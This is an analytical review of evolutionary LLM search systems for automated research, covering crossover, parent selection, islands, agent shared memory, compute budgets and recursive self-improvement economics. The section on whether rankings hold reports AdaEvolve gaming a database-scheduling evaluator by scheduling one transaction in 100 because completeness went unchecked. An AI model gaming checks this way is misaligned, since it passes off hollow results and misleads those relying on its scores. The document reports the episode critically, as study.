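Combination matters most when changes depend on each other. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a training recipe has a loss of 3.280.

| Recipe (invented numbers) | Loss |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.280 |
| Baseline with change A | 3.282 |
| Baseline with change B | 3.281 |
| Baseline with A and B | 3.276 |

Change A might be a higher learning rate that makes training unstable. Change B might be an extra normalization step that slows learning at the old rate but keeps the higher rate stable. If the effects simply added up, the two together would give

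$$3.280+0.002+0.001=3.283.$$

The actual loss is 3.276, so the interaction between the changes is worth 0.007, more than the whole gain of 0.004.

A search that keeps a change only if it improves the score discards both A alone (3.282) and B alone (3.281). The baseline, at 3.280, remains the only parent, so every later attempt at A or B alone fails in the same way. The search therefore cannot reach 3.276 through a sequence of single improvements.

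When changes A and B each fail alone but work together, a search can still find the combination in three ways. The model can propose both changes in one edit, as it did with the residual blocks and AdamW in the AlphaEvolve illustration. A search that keeps some worse candidates can add B to the program that already has A. The search can also cross the program that has only A with the one that has only B, if both are still in the archive.

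Trying every pair of changes is rarely practical. A hundred possible changes form 4,950 pairs. At autoresearch's five minutes per attempt, testing the single changes takes a little over eight hours on one GPU, while testing the pairs takes about 17 days. A language model helps if it can guess from the code which changes to combine, and a good guess could make a crossover prompt worthwhile.

In this example, noise can help a search find the pair. The nanoGPT speedrun's acceptance rule implied a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between seeds. With that much noise, a single run of B would beat the baseline's true average about one time in five, so a search that ran B only once might keep it by luck and then find the pair by adding A. A search that ran B eight times would almost always reject it, and if it also discards everything it rejects, it can lose stepping stones like B.

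### What combination and reflection add

The clearest measurement of crossover comes from software repair, not AI research. *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026) describes EvolRepair, a system that groups candidate repairs by which tests they pass so that crossover can combine repairs that fix different faults. The researchers removed or replaced one part of the system at a time.

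| Version of EvolRepair | Pass@1 (one answer) | Pass@3 (three answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 96.63% | 98.18% |
| No crossover | 94.50% | 96.84% |
| Crossover of ordinary pairs | 93.67% | 95.92% |
| No mutation | 88.11% | 91.83% |

Removing crossover lowered performance by about two percentage points, compared with about eight and a half for removing mutation. Crossover between ordinary pairs did slightly worse than no crossover, so the benefit came from the choice of parents. The result is therefore harder to apply to training recipes. A repair passes some tests and fails others, which shows where two candidates complement each other, but a training run typically returns a single loss, so the losses of A and B above give no indication that the two would combine well.

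Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed on two mathematical problems, with three runs per setting. Performance fell when the model always started from the initial program, when the prompt contained no added context, and when the model could not evolve its own instructions, which they tested on only one of the problems. They plotted these results but gave no numbers in the text. None of the tests isolates the effect of recombination, which would require a version that still builds on earlier candidates but shows the model only the parent, without the inspirations. The context test doesn't isolate the effect of literature either, because context also includes instructions and code written by the user.

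There is even less direct evidence that written reflection helps. ShinkaEvolve keeps a scratchpad, where a model periodically summarizes what has worked and adds recommendations to later prompts. The main ablations by Lange and colleagues cover how parents and language models are chosen and a filter against near-duplicate code, but not the scratchpad or crossover. CoEvo keeps a library of up to 30 written lessons, adding one when a change raises the score. On data outside the range used for fitting, it had lower errors than a rival system on all four test problems with the older of two language models, and on three with the newer one. But CoEvo also differs from the rival in how it develops ideas and represents solutions, so these comparisons don't isolate the library's effect.

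Shahhosseini and colleagues report a comparison of research ideas generated with different kinds of access to the literature. A system that followed links through a graph of earlier ideas received a novelty score of 3.83, a system that arranged papers in a chain received 3.21, and a model prompted without literature received 2.44. These scores measure how novel the ideas looked, not whether they would lower the loss in an experiment.

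### What the model changes when nobody tells it what to change

A language model prompted for a new idea may return only a different learning rate. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on mathematical and competitive-programming tasks. A language model classified every edit into one of nine types, and people independently labelled a sample of 200 edits to check its classifications.

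Tuning numerical settings was the most common type of edit, but other edits were more likely to help. The odds of a higher score were 1.55 times as large for changes to a program's architecture, 1.61 times for changes to its efficiency, and 3.58 times for edits that brought in outside software. The last figure is less reliable because it is based on 104 edits, and this was the only type where the model's labels did not agree well with the human ones.

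Many changes also undid earlier ones. In the median run, about 30 percent of added lines were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically about five rounds earlier. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of these lines may be routine code that many versions need, but a search that keeps restoring deleted lines uses some of its resources to revisit code it has already tried.

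The language model itself may be one cause of this repetition. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a model change a small program 300 times in a row without selection, accepting every valid result. The programs controlled an agent on a grid and used a tiny language of conditions, loops and moves. In 87 percent of the chains, more than 93 percent of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Most of the remaining variety came from substitutions such as left for right. Random mutation in the same language did not become repetitive in this way, so the small language alone does not explain the repetition.

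The model in that experiment was given only the current program and the permitted vocabulary. A real search can also provide scores, a second parent and a list of earlier attempts. The result is therefore better evidence about repeated mutation on its own than about complete systems. It is still a reason to put varied programs into the prompt, and to reject near-copies before running them, as ShinkaEvolve does.

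### Recombination and novelty

A common objection to language models is that they only recombine what they saw in training. In *ResearchEVO*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that systems that write research papers automatically have this problem, because they draw their discoveries from the model's memory and cannot find solutions outside the training data. They contrast these systems with their own evolutionary search, which selects code by its measured performance.

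In an evolutionary search, a language model writes the candidates, and the evaluator can only choose among them. Selection lets improvements accumulate, since each round starts from code that earlier rounds have improved. One AlphaEvolve search went through 15 mutations to reach a faster method of matrix multiplication. The final method was better than any published one, so the model could hardly have recalled it, but the changes that produced it included AdamW, added noise and clipping, which are all familiar tools. Similarly, one of ResearchEVO's discoveries combines residual connections with a trust region, which limits how far each update can go. Both techniques are old, though Zhao and colleagues may well be right that nobody had proposed the mechanism in that field before.

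The usual reply is that much human research also recombines existing ideas. AdamW, for example, combines the Adam optimizer with weight decay, an older idea, in a way that works better than the previous combination. Shahhosseini and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity: combining existing ideas, exploring within an accepted framework, and changing the framework itself. They place current language-model methods mostly in the first two, though they describe this as a conceptual judgement rather than a measured result. The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks recombination can't count as discovery, but it doesn't show that models combine ideas as widely as people do, or that they can change a framework.

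If the objection is taken broadly enough, it is also impossible to test, because every program combines known operations. The narrower question of whether the model's training data already contained this combination for this problem does have an answer.

The dates of test questions give some evidence of whether a model is relying on memory. Lange and colleagues evolved a procedure for answering questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, then tried it on other years. It helped less on the 2023 questions than on those from 2025. They suggest that the model may have seen the 2023 questions in training, which would leave less room for improvement. The 2025 gain is harder to attribute to remembered answers, but the years may differ in difficulty, and the model could still have remembered a method. Guo and colleagues used physics problems that other researchers had modified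 so that a model could not simply recall the formula, but it could still recall a way of finding one.

Pelleriti and colleagues replayed 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score, giving a model the same prompt ten times for each. The replays almost never reproduced the original program, but the median replay reached 76 percent of its score with different code. The prompt evidently supplied much of what the model needed. However, every prompt included earlier programs, so the test can't show whether the model drew on the archive or on its training. Repeating it with only the starting program and the task description would help distinguish the two. If the model still wrote the winning combination in a few attempts, the search had contributed little to it. Recall from training would be a poor explanation if the combination appeared only when both parent programs were in the prompt.

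Researchers must also show that the combination itself produced the gain. In another test, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only their numerical settings, using 24 evaluations for each program. Tuning alone matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of the 15 cases where they made that comparison. To support a claim to a new combination, researchers therefore need to run each of the four recipes from the invented example on several seeds and tune each with the same effort. If the tuned baseline matches the combination, the search found better settings rather than a new idea.

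## Choosing which candidates to keep and build on

The original autoresearch always builds on the best program so far, a rule called hill climbing. Hill climbing makes fast progress while single changes still help, but it gets stuck when an improvement needs two changes at once, like A and B in the invented example above.

A selection rule therefore has to split a limited number of attempts between exploitation, which refines programs that already score well, and exploration, which works on weaker or less familiar ones. One of ShinkaEvolve's rules makes the trade-off adjustable. Lange and colleagues rank the programs from best ($r=1$) to worst and pick program $i$ with probability

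$$p_i=\frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j r_j^{-\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha=0$, every program has the same chance of being selected. With four programs and $\alpha=1$, the best gets 48 percent of the attempts and the worst gets 12 percent. As $\alpha$ grows, the rule approaches hill climbing.

Lange and colleagues compared selection rules on circle packing, where a program has to fit 26 circles into a square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Hill climbing started well but soon levelled off. The search kept improving under a rule that also favoured neglected programs, and it did worst when it always went back to the starting program.

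### Keeping the best of each kind

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, a simple form of quality-diversity search that works like the grid of walking robots in *Evolution through Large Models*. The designer chooses a few features and divides each into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a cell, and the best candidate in each cell is its elite. The following pseudocode simplifies the version in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017).

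```
archive = empty grid
put the starting program and its score in the matching cell
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = random program from the archive
    child  = changed copy of parent
    cell   = the cell that matches child's features
    score  = evaluator(child)
    if cell is empty or score > the score in cell:
        put child and score in cell
return archive
```

Suppose a search for image classifiers sorts networks by depth (shallow or deep) and memory use (low or high), which gives a grid of four cells.

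| Round | Parent | Child | Cell | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | P0 | shallow, low memory | 80% | starts the archive |
| 1 | P0 | P1 | shallow, low memory | 83% | replaces P0 |
| 2 | P1 | P2 | deep, low memory | 71% | stays, as the cell was empty |
| 3 | P1 | P3 | shallow, low memory | 82% | drops out, as P1 is better |
| 4 | P2 | P4 | deep, low memory | 86% | replaces P2 |
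| 5 | P4 | P5 | deep, high memory | 85% | stays, as the cell was empty |

The search drops P3, which scores 82 percent, and keeps P2, which scores 71 percent, because P2 is the only deep network. P2 trains badly, so P4 modifies it by adding shortcuts around its layers. This change helps deep networks much more than shallow ones, and P4 becomes the best program in the archive. Hill climbing would have discarded P2 in round 2, leaving no deep network to add the shortcuts to.

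Mouret (2018) points out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the main drawback is the number of evaluations needed. Three features with ten ranges each make 1,000 cells. A search with 100 attempts leaves at least 900 of them empty, and at autoresearch's five minutes per attempt, even 1,000 attempts take about three and a half days on one GPU. When the grid is that empty, nearly every child lands in a free cell, so the archive rejects almost nothing and most parents are weak. The sign of this failure is that the archive keeps growing while its best score doesn't improve.

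The candidates in a full grid can differ in the chosen features and still have similar code. Mouret argues that the elites probably have similar designs even though they behave differently, which could make them easier to recombine.

GEPA, a system from UC Berkeley, keeps candidates that do best on different parts of the evaluation instead of using a hand-made grid, according to the university's *AI-Driven Research at Berkeley*. This needs an evaluator that returns several scores rather than a single loss.

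### Separate populations

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, preserves variety by dividing its population of programs into islands that evolve independently, so a successful program on one island cannot crowd out the programs on another (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*).

To build a prompt, FunSearch first picks an island. Each island's programs are grouped into clusters by "signature", which Bau Lab's *Extending Applications of FunSearch* explains as the list of a program's scores on the individual test cases. Fifty copies with the same scores form one cluster, so they don't dominate the draw. FunSearch favours higher-scoring clusters and shorter programs. It draws two programs, labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, and has the language model write version 2.

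The documentation of LLM4AD, a platform for designing algorithms with language models, describes the draw as a softmax with a falling temperature. If cluster $c$ has score $s_c$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_c=\frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}.$$

If two clusters score 1.0 and 0.9, the better one gets 73 percent of the draws at $T=0.1$ and more than 99 percent at $T=0.02$. As the temperature falls, the search therefore shifts from exploration to exploitation.

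At regular intervals, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program, empties the worst half, and restarts each emptied island with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. If the best scores on four islands are 90, 84, 71 and 60, the last two islands restart with the program that scored 90 or the one that scored 84. Resets stop the search from spending half its attempts on poor islands, but they can also delete a stepping stone on one of those islands. After several resets, all the islands may descend from the same program, which becomes visible in the ancestry records earlier than in the scores.

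FunSearch's best-known test was the cap set problem of finding the largest set of points with no three in a line. It found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known, though only 4 of 140 runs found one of that size. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports an ablation on a related problem. The complete system found a full solution in two of five runs, a version with one program per prompt in one of five, and a version with a single island in none of five.

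Two successes in five runs with islands, against none in five without, is weak evidence that islands help. If islands made no difference, both successes would still fall in the complete system's five runs more than one time in five. The complete system's higher average score adds some support. Islands add little overhead, but they divide the budget of attempts. That matters little for FunSearch, which generates two million programs per experiment at an estimated cost of $800 to $1,400, but ten islands sharing 100 attempts get only ten each.

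### Neglected parents and near-copies

In ShinkaEvolve, each island's best program never migrates, which keeps the islands distinct. Within an island, the weighted rule from the circle-packing comparison gives program $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(F_i-F_{\text{med}})}}\times\frac{1}{1+N_i},$$

where $F_i$ is its score, $F_{\text{med}}$ the median score, $N_i$ the number of children it already has, and $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. The chance of selection is the program's share of the total weight. The idea comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. With invented scores and $\lambda=10$, the rule works out as follows.

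| Score | Children so far | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8 | 18% |
| 0.80 | 1 | 56% |
| 0.60 | 0 | 26% |

The best program gets the smallest share of the next attempts because eight attempts have already built on it. The drawback is that the weakest program gets a quarter of them, though its share falls with each child it produces.

ShinkaEvolve tries to reject children without meaningful differences from existing programs before running them. An embedding model converts each child's code into a list of numbers, giving similar texts similar numbers. If the child's similarity to any program on the island exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system rejects the child if it is not. On circle packing, the similarity filter brought a large gain, and the language-model judge added little.

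The filter requires extra model calls, so it is most useful when evaluation takes a lot of compute. But it compares programs by their text rather than their behaviour. A new learning rate changes only a few characters, yet Pelleriti and colleagues found that tuning such numbers could often match a run's final best score. Without a judge, the filter could reject these changes as duplicates. It could also accept programs that do the same thing with different code, so a population of near-copies may look varied. One warning sign is many different-looking programs with identical scores on every test.

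ShinkaEvolve also has to choose which language model writes the next change, and it adapts a rule from gambling problems, UCB1. In its standard form, UCB1 picks the model with the highest value of

$$\bar r_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar r_j$ is model $j$'s average reward, $n_j$ the number of times the search has used it, and $n$ the total number of calls. The second term is a bonus for models with few trials. Lange and colleagues compute the reward from the child's gain $g$ over its parent or the starting program, whichever was better, as $e^{\max(g,0)}-1$, and then rescale it. A failed change earns nothing, and before rescaling, a gain of 2 earns almost four times as much as a gain of 1. This favours models that occasionally make a big improvement over those that reliably make small ones.

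The evidence for this part is less clear. The paper's text says the adaptive choice "significantly" outperforms a uniform mix of models, but the figure caption says "slightly".

A strong starting program can limit how far the search explores, whichever rule selects the parents. When ShinkaEvolve started from strong solutions to ten programming contests, it improved them by about 2.3 percent on average, but the new programs stayed close to the originals. Lange and colleagues suggest that the search may overfit to its starting point.

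### Tree search

Any of these searches can be drawn as a tree, with each candidate below its parent. Tree search uses that structure to decide which branches to extend and which to cut. In beam search, the system keeps the best few candidates, makes several children from each, and keeps the best few again. Other methods keep the whole tree and give less-explored branches a bonus like the one in UCB1. In a plain tree search, each candidate has a single parent, so gains from two branches can't combine without a recombination step.

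*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal et al., 2026) compared four fixed selection rules on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which is to place points in a square so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Beam search and best-of-N sampling did best, keeping the top few candidates as parents was slower, and MAP-Elites lagged behind. All four levelled off early. This is only one problem, and its gains come mostly from small adjustments to a reasonable layout, which favours methods that concentrate on the best candidates. These methods can do worse when progress needs a new design, because the few candidates they keep may all be closely related.

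K-Search, another Berkeley system, tries to avoid dropping a promising branch too early. It separates the plan for a faster GPU program from the code that implements it, so it can follow a plan through several steps even when the first ones bring no speed-up. Its developers report that, across four tasks, its programs were on average about 2.1 times as fast as those from evolutionary search.

### Rewriting the search strategy

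Liu and colleagues built EvoX on the premise that no fixed rule suits every problem, or even every stage of one. In EvoX a language model writes the selection rule as a short program. The rule decides how to store candidates, which parent to use, which other programs to show, and whether to request a small refinement, a structural change or any change at all. The search then alternates between using a rule and reviewing it:

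1. Run the current rule for a window of $W$ attempts, set at 10 percent of the budget.
2. Measure the gain $\Delta$ in the best score over the window.
3. If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold, keep the rule. Otherwise have GPT-5 write a new one, based on earlier rules, their results and statistics about the archive.
4. Check that the new rule is valid and switch to it, keeping all the candidates found so far.

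Each rule also gets a score, which helps determine which rules GPT-5 builds on:

$$J=\frac{\Delta\,\log(1+s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt{W}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{start}}$ is the best score at the start of the window. The logarithm gives more weight to gains made from a high starting score, when improvement is usually harder.

In one run, EvoX had 100 attempts to write a filter for a noisy signal. It began by choosing parents at random and at attempt 20 switched to refining the best program, which barely raised the score. At attempt 40 it began pairing filters with complementary strengths, such as a smooth but slow one with a fast one, and the score rose by 0.119, the largest jump of the run. Later rules made structural changes to neglected programs and finally polished the leaders, which raised the score by 0.056 and 0.022. The final score was 34.1 percent higher than with random parents throughout.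 The example shows how the switching works, but a window of about ten attempts is too short to tell a good rule from a lucky one.

Liu and colleagues compared EvoX with GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve's approach, with 100 attempts per task. On 172 programming problems, EvoX's median score was 75.5 out of 100, against 56.2 for the best of the others. EvoX had the highest average over three runs on six of eight mathematical tasks with GPT-5 and on seven with Gemini 3.0 Pro. One of the GPT-5 wins is doubtful because EvoX's average on the signal task is 0.7106 in the main results but 0.6580 in the appendix, which would put GEPA ahead.

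The appendix also includes a search that picks parents uniformly at random from everything it has tried. EvoX had a better average than this random search in 26 of 28 comparisons. But random search had a better average than OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on three of the six computer-systems tasks, with either language model. With a strong model and only 100 attempts, an elaborate fixed rule may therefore work less well than choosing parents at random.

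EvoX was inexpensive on the triangle problem even though it rewrote the rule. It spent less than $1 on model calls to generate candidates before passing a score of 0.031, as did GEPA, while ShinkaEvolve needed $7.60 and OpenEvolve $15.40.

### Agents with a shared memory

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and leaves most of these choices to coding agents. Each agent has its own workspace and access to a shared set of files, with folders for scored attempts, notes and "skills", which are reusable scripts and procedures. The agent decides which earlier programs to read, what to try, when to test it privately and when to submit it to the evaluator. Automatic prompts remind it to take notes, organize them from time to time, and reconsider its direction after several rounds without improvement.

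With one agent, CORAL matched or beat OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX on all 11 mathematical and systems tasks, with all methods running on Claude Opus 4.6. It typically needed 5 to 20 evaluations, while the others needed 60 to 100. These counts make CORAL look more efficient than it was, because they exclude the agents' private tests. On two of the tasks that allowed such tests, agents ran them in about 60 percent of attempts. An agent may also make many model calls between submissions, while the other methods usually make one.

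The hardest test, from Anthropic, was to write a program that finishes in as few processor cycles as possible. The starting program took 147,734 cycles, and the best known result was 1,363.

| System | Cycles | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 2,740 | 363 |
| CORAL, one agent | 1,350 | 56 |
| CORAL, four agents | 1,103 | 596 |

When Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from writing notes and skills, its result worsened from 1,350 to 1,601 cycles on one task and by less than 4 percent on two others. They also compared four agents that shared with each other against the best of four agents working separately, and the sharing agents did better on all three tasks tested. On the Anthropic task, the shared search also used more than four times as many evaluations as a single agent. Sharing may have kept the search going, since the runs continued until they stopped improving, but the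 comparison does not control for the number of evaluations.

About 36 percent of attempts on the Anthropic task built on another agent's program, and 17 percent of these set a new best score, compared with 9 percent of all attempts. Borrowing may not have caused the higher rate, since agents presumably borrow the programs that look most promising.

Shared memory can also spread mistakes. On a packing task, the agents kept a folder of approaches that "NEVER worked". Such a list helps agents avoid repeating failures, but if it included a change like A in the invented example, an agent that trusted the list would never try A with B. All four agents can then settle on the same approach even if none of their programs are copies.

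### Whether the rankings hold

Comparisons between whole systems don't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because the systems also differ in their prompts and other components. SkyDiscover, an open framework from Berkeley, separates the search into four replaceable parts that build the prompt, generate candidates, evaluate them and select among them. EvoX and AdaEvolve both run on it. AdaEvolve adjusts the balance of exploration and exploitation according to recent progress.

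Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, used SkyDiscover to compare EvoX, AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve with the same language model and evaluators. They ran each strategy 40 times per task, with 200 attempts in each run. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX ranked last by its average run but first by the best of its 40 runs. A strategy whose results vary more between runs gains more from repetition, so the better choice depends on how many runs the user can do. The three or four runs behind most of the results above are too few to settle a close ranking.

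On a task about scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve scored 21,277, about four times any earlier score, by using a loophole. AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction out of every 100 and skipped the rest, and the evaluator never checked that the schedule was complete. OpenEvolve's best program, which scored 4,973, also dropped transactions, while EvoX's, which scored 4,386, scheduled them all. CORAL's score of 4,566 on the same task is higher than EvoX's, so its program needs to be checked for dropped transactions before the score counts as evidence for shared memory.

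## How much compute the search needs

The comparison by Oved and colleagues took 8,000 evaluations for each strategy on each task. That much repetition is affordable when a candidate only has to schedule database transactions. If each candidate had to train a small language model for five hours on one GPU, the same comparison would take 40,000 GPU-hours per strategy and task. (A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.)

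### The cost of a search

Let $N$ be the number of candidates, $m$ the cost of the model calls that produce one candidate, and $e$ the cost of evaluating it. After the search, researchers test $k$ finalists $r$ times each, at a cost of $v$ per test. The total is

$$\text{cost}=N(m+e)+k\,r\,v.$$

The validation term $v$ can be large. A single record claim in Prime Intellect's speedrun takes eight training runs, and $v$ is much larger than $e$ when the final test uses a bigger model.

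The balance between $m$ and $e$ depends mostly on how long an evaluation takes. The next table uses invented prices of $0.20 per candidate for model calls, $3 per GPU-hour and $0.05 per CPU core-hour. The first two evaluation times are also invented.

| Task | One evaluation | Evaluation cost | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 seconds on one core | $0.0001 | $0.20 |
| GPU kernel | 1 minute on one GPU | $0.05 | $0.20 |
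| autoresearch | 5 minutes on one GPU | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| New network design | 5.6 GPU-hours | $17 | $0.20 |

At these prices, model calls and evaluation cost the same when an evaluation takes four minutes on one GPU. For mathematics and kernels, most of the money goes on the language model. For network designs, free model calls would cut the bill by about 1 percent, while halving the number of candidates would halve it. An agent that thinks for hours about each idea would increase the share spent on model calls.

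With a cheap model, evaluation makes up a larger share of the cost. FunSearch's $800 to $1,400 for two million programs is at most 0.07 cents per program, and even a one-minute test on a processor core would cost more at the invented price. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast language model over a better, slower one. They typically ran 15 processes that called the model and 150 that evaluated programs, and five ordinary servers were enough for the evaluation.

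Even if each run is cheap, a discovery can be expensive when most runs fail. Only 4 of FunSearch's 140 runs, or one in 35, found the record cap set. If each run cost $800 to $1,400, a success cost $28,000 to $49,000 on average. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which tested FunSearch on three kinds of problem, found little benefit in extending a search and recommends many short ones instead. It also found that language models with different prices sometimes gave similar results.

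### Published budgets

The 5.6 GPU-hours in the table come from ASI-ARCH, which Xu, Liu and colleagues used to search for better forms of linear attention (*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, 2025). Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation in standard attention but only doubles it in linear attention.

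| Search | What it tested | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, triangle problem | up to 100 programs | $7.60 in model calls to pass a set score |
| FunSearch, one run | about 2 million programs | $800 to $1,400 |
| autoresearch, one night | about 100 training recipes | about 8 GPU-hours |
| NanoGPT-Bench, one agent | speedrun recipes | about 520 GPU-hours in 2.7 days |
| METR's speedrun test, one agent | speedrun recipes | up to $10,000 and five days |
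| Prime Intellect's longest run | speedrun recipes | about 1,670 GPU-hours in 8.7 days |
| ASI-ARCH, small models only | 1,773 network designs | about 10,000 GPU-hours |
| ASI-ARCH, whole project | the same designs, with larger tests of the best | about 20,000 GPU-hours |

Prime Intellect's list of similar experiments is the source of the budgets for NanoGPT-Bench, from the company Intology, and for the test by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR's $10,000 includes the GPUs, while ShinkaEvolve's $7.60 covers only the language model. AlphaEvolve can use on the order of 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate, so evaluating a thousand at that rate would take about 100,000 compute-hours.

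ASI-ARCH reduces $e$ by rejecting weak proposals before training. One check compares the idea with the five most similar earlier ones, and another looks for faults in the code. During training, a monitor stops any run that is more than twice as slow as the baseline or has a suspiciously low loss.

In Prime Intellect's experiments, two runs with the same model and agent scaffold were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so a single run is weak evidence of how good a model is. Repeating runs at full length would have taken too much compute. For most models, the company therefore started at least three runs, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising. This saves compute but can discard runs that would have improved later, and the final figure reflects a model's best run rather than its typical one.

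### The price of a full-size test

ASI-ARCH used 20,000 GPU-hours for 1,773 experiments, an average of about 11 GPU-hours each. Small models took half the total, or 5.6 GPU-hours per experiment, and the rest presumably went mainly on testing the best designs at larger sizes.

One test on 1,000 GPUs for a day takes 24,000 GPU-hours, more than the whole ASI-ARCH project. Testing all 1,773 designs this way would take about 43 million GPU-hours, or $128 million at the invented price. The tests would take almost five years if run one after another on the same 1,000 GPUs. Running them in parallel on more GPUs would be faster, but the search would have to choose many candidates before seeing the results of the others, so it would lose some of the benefit of building on earlier work.

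For this reason, searches use proxy tasks. ASI-ARCH first trained each design with 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of text. Xu and colleagues then trained about 150 selected designs with 340 million parameters on the same amount of text. Finally, they trained five designs with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so each of these final runs needed nearly a thousand times the compute of a first-stage run.

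### Whether small gains carry over

Xu and colleagues list 105 designs that they judged better than existing ones at 340 million parameters. For 100 of these, they compare training loss with that of Gated DeltaNet, a strong design by human researchers, at both this size and a smaller one. The average lead falls by about 70 percent, from 0.164 at the smaller size to 0.050 at the larger. The design with the largest lead at the smaller size, 0.261, led by only 0.032 at the larger, which is below average.

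The small test still helps to choose between designs. A design's lead in loss at the small size has a correlation of about 0.5 with its lead at the larger size, so it accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation there. On benchmark questions, however, the two leads are almost uncorrelated. One design's lead fell from 4.1 points at the small size to 1.3 at the larger one, while the eventual winner's rose from 0.4 to 2.5. Noise may be part of the reason, because the small models answered only 500 questions per benchmark. The list also leaves out designs that failed at the larger size, and a complete set might show a stronger relationship.

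A small test can also miss a good idea. Gated DeltaNet improves on an earlier human design, DeltaNet, by only 0.007 at the small size but by 0.029 at the larger one. A search that used only the small models' loss could easily have discarded the change as noise.

Some of the gain remained at 1.3 billion parameters. On average, the five finalists scored 0.77 percentage points above DeltaNet on the benchmarks used in the search and 0.29 points above it on six new ones. However, Xu and colleagues compared the designs after training them on equal amounts of text, and the finalists trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet. With the same GPU-hours, DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48 percent more text, which might have eliminated the finalists' lead.

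This is good evidence that tests on small models can identify designs worth testing further, but much weaker evidence that the winning designs would improve a company's largest model. The evidence also comes from a single kind of network design. A change that makes a kernel faster without altering its output is less risky to transfer, though the speed-up may depend on the chip and the size of the data.

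### What organizations are buying

Recursive raised $650 million before it had published any results from its search. According to Amazon (2026), GV and Greycroft led the investment, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Nvidia and AMD Ventures, the chip maker AMD's investment arm, also took part. In July 2026, Recursive signed a multi-year, $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The two companies also plan to jointly develop infrastructure for automated research.

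If the whole $410 million went on GPUs at $3 an hour, it would buy about 137 million GPU-hours. That is enough for 6,800 projects the size of ASI-ARCH, but only three searches that test each of 1,773 candidates on 1,000 GPUs for a day. The contract also has to cover other costs, such as storage. An AWS executive says in the announcement that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute", though AWS sells compute and would benefit from that demand.

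OpenAI's spending shows what the agents themselves cost. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organization used more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices, and someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. According to Willison's description of a chart in the report, the median was near zero in February, about $50 in April and about $150 in June.

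At the made-up price, $600 would also rent eight GPUs for a day. In total, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, although before June they ran for fewer hours than people worked. These figures cover all kinds of coding and research help, so they don't show how much OpenAI spends on evolutionary search. They also measure use rather than progress, and OpenAI's cost may be lower than the customer price.

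The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its supply of compute has also grown a lot since 2025, so the agents may not account for all of the increase. It adds that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

One episode suggests that compute is already scarce at OpenAI. In August, the company restricted work on Astra, its newest model, for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, but researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run and moved enough work to other models to make up about 85 percent of the drop.

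### Whether compute will limit automated research

If agents can propose experiments at almost no cost, the supply of GPUs may limit the pace of research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress could still keep accelerating without growth in human labour or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their calculation multiplies three quantities. The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$, divided by the growth rate of research effort, $g_R$. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model needs less compute to reach the same ability. The second, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the percentage by which research effort grows when AI capability grows by 1 percent. The third, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is the percentage by which capability grows when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. Progress accelerates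 by itself if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first term is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate the third term at 6.5. The second term therefore has to exceed $1/6.5\approx0.15$, which means that a model one point higher on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

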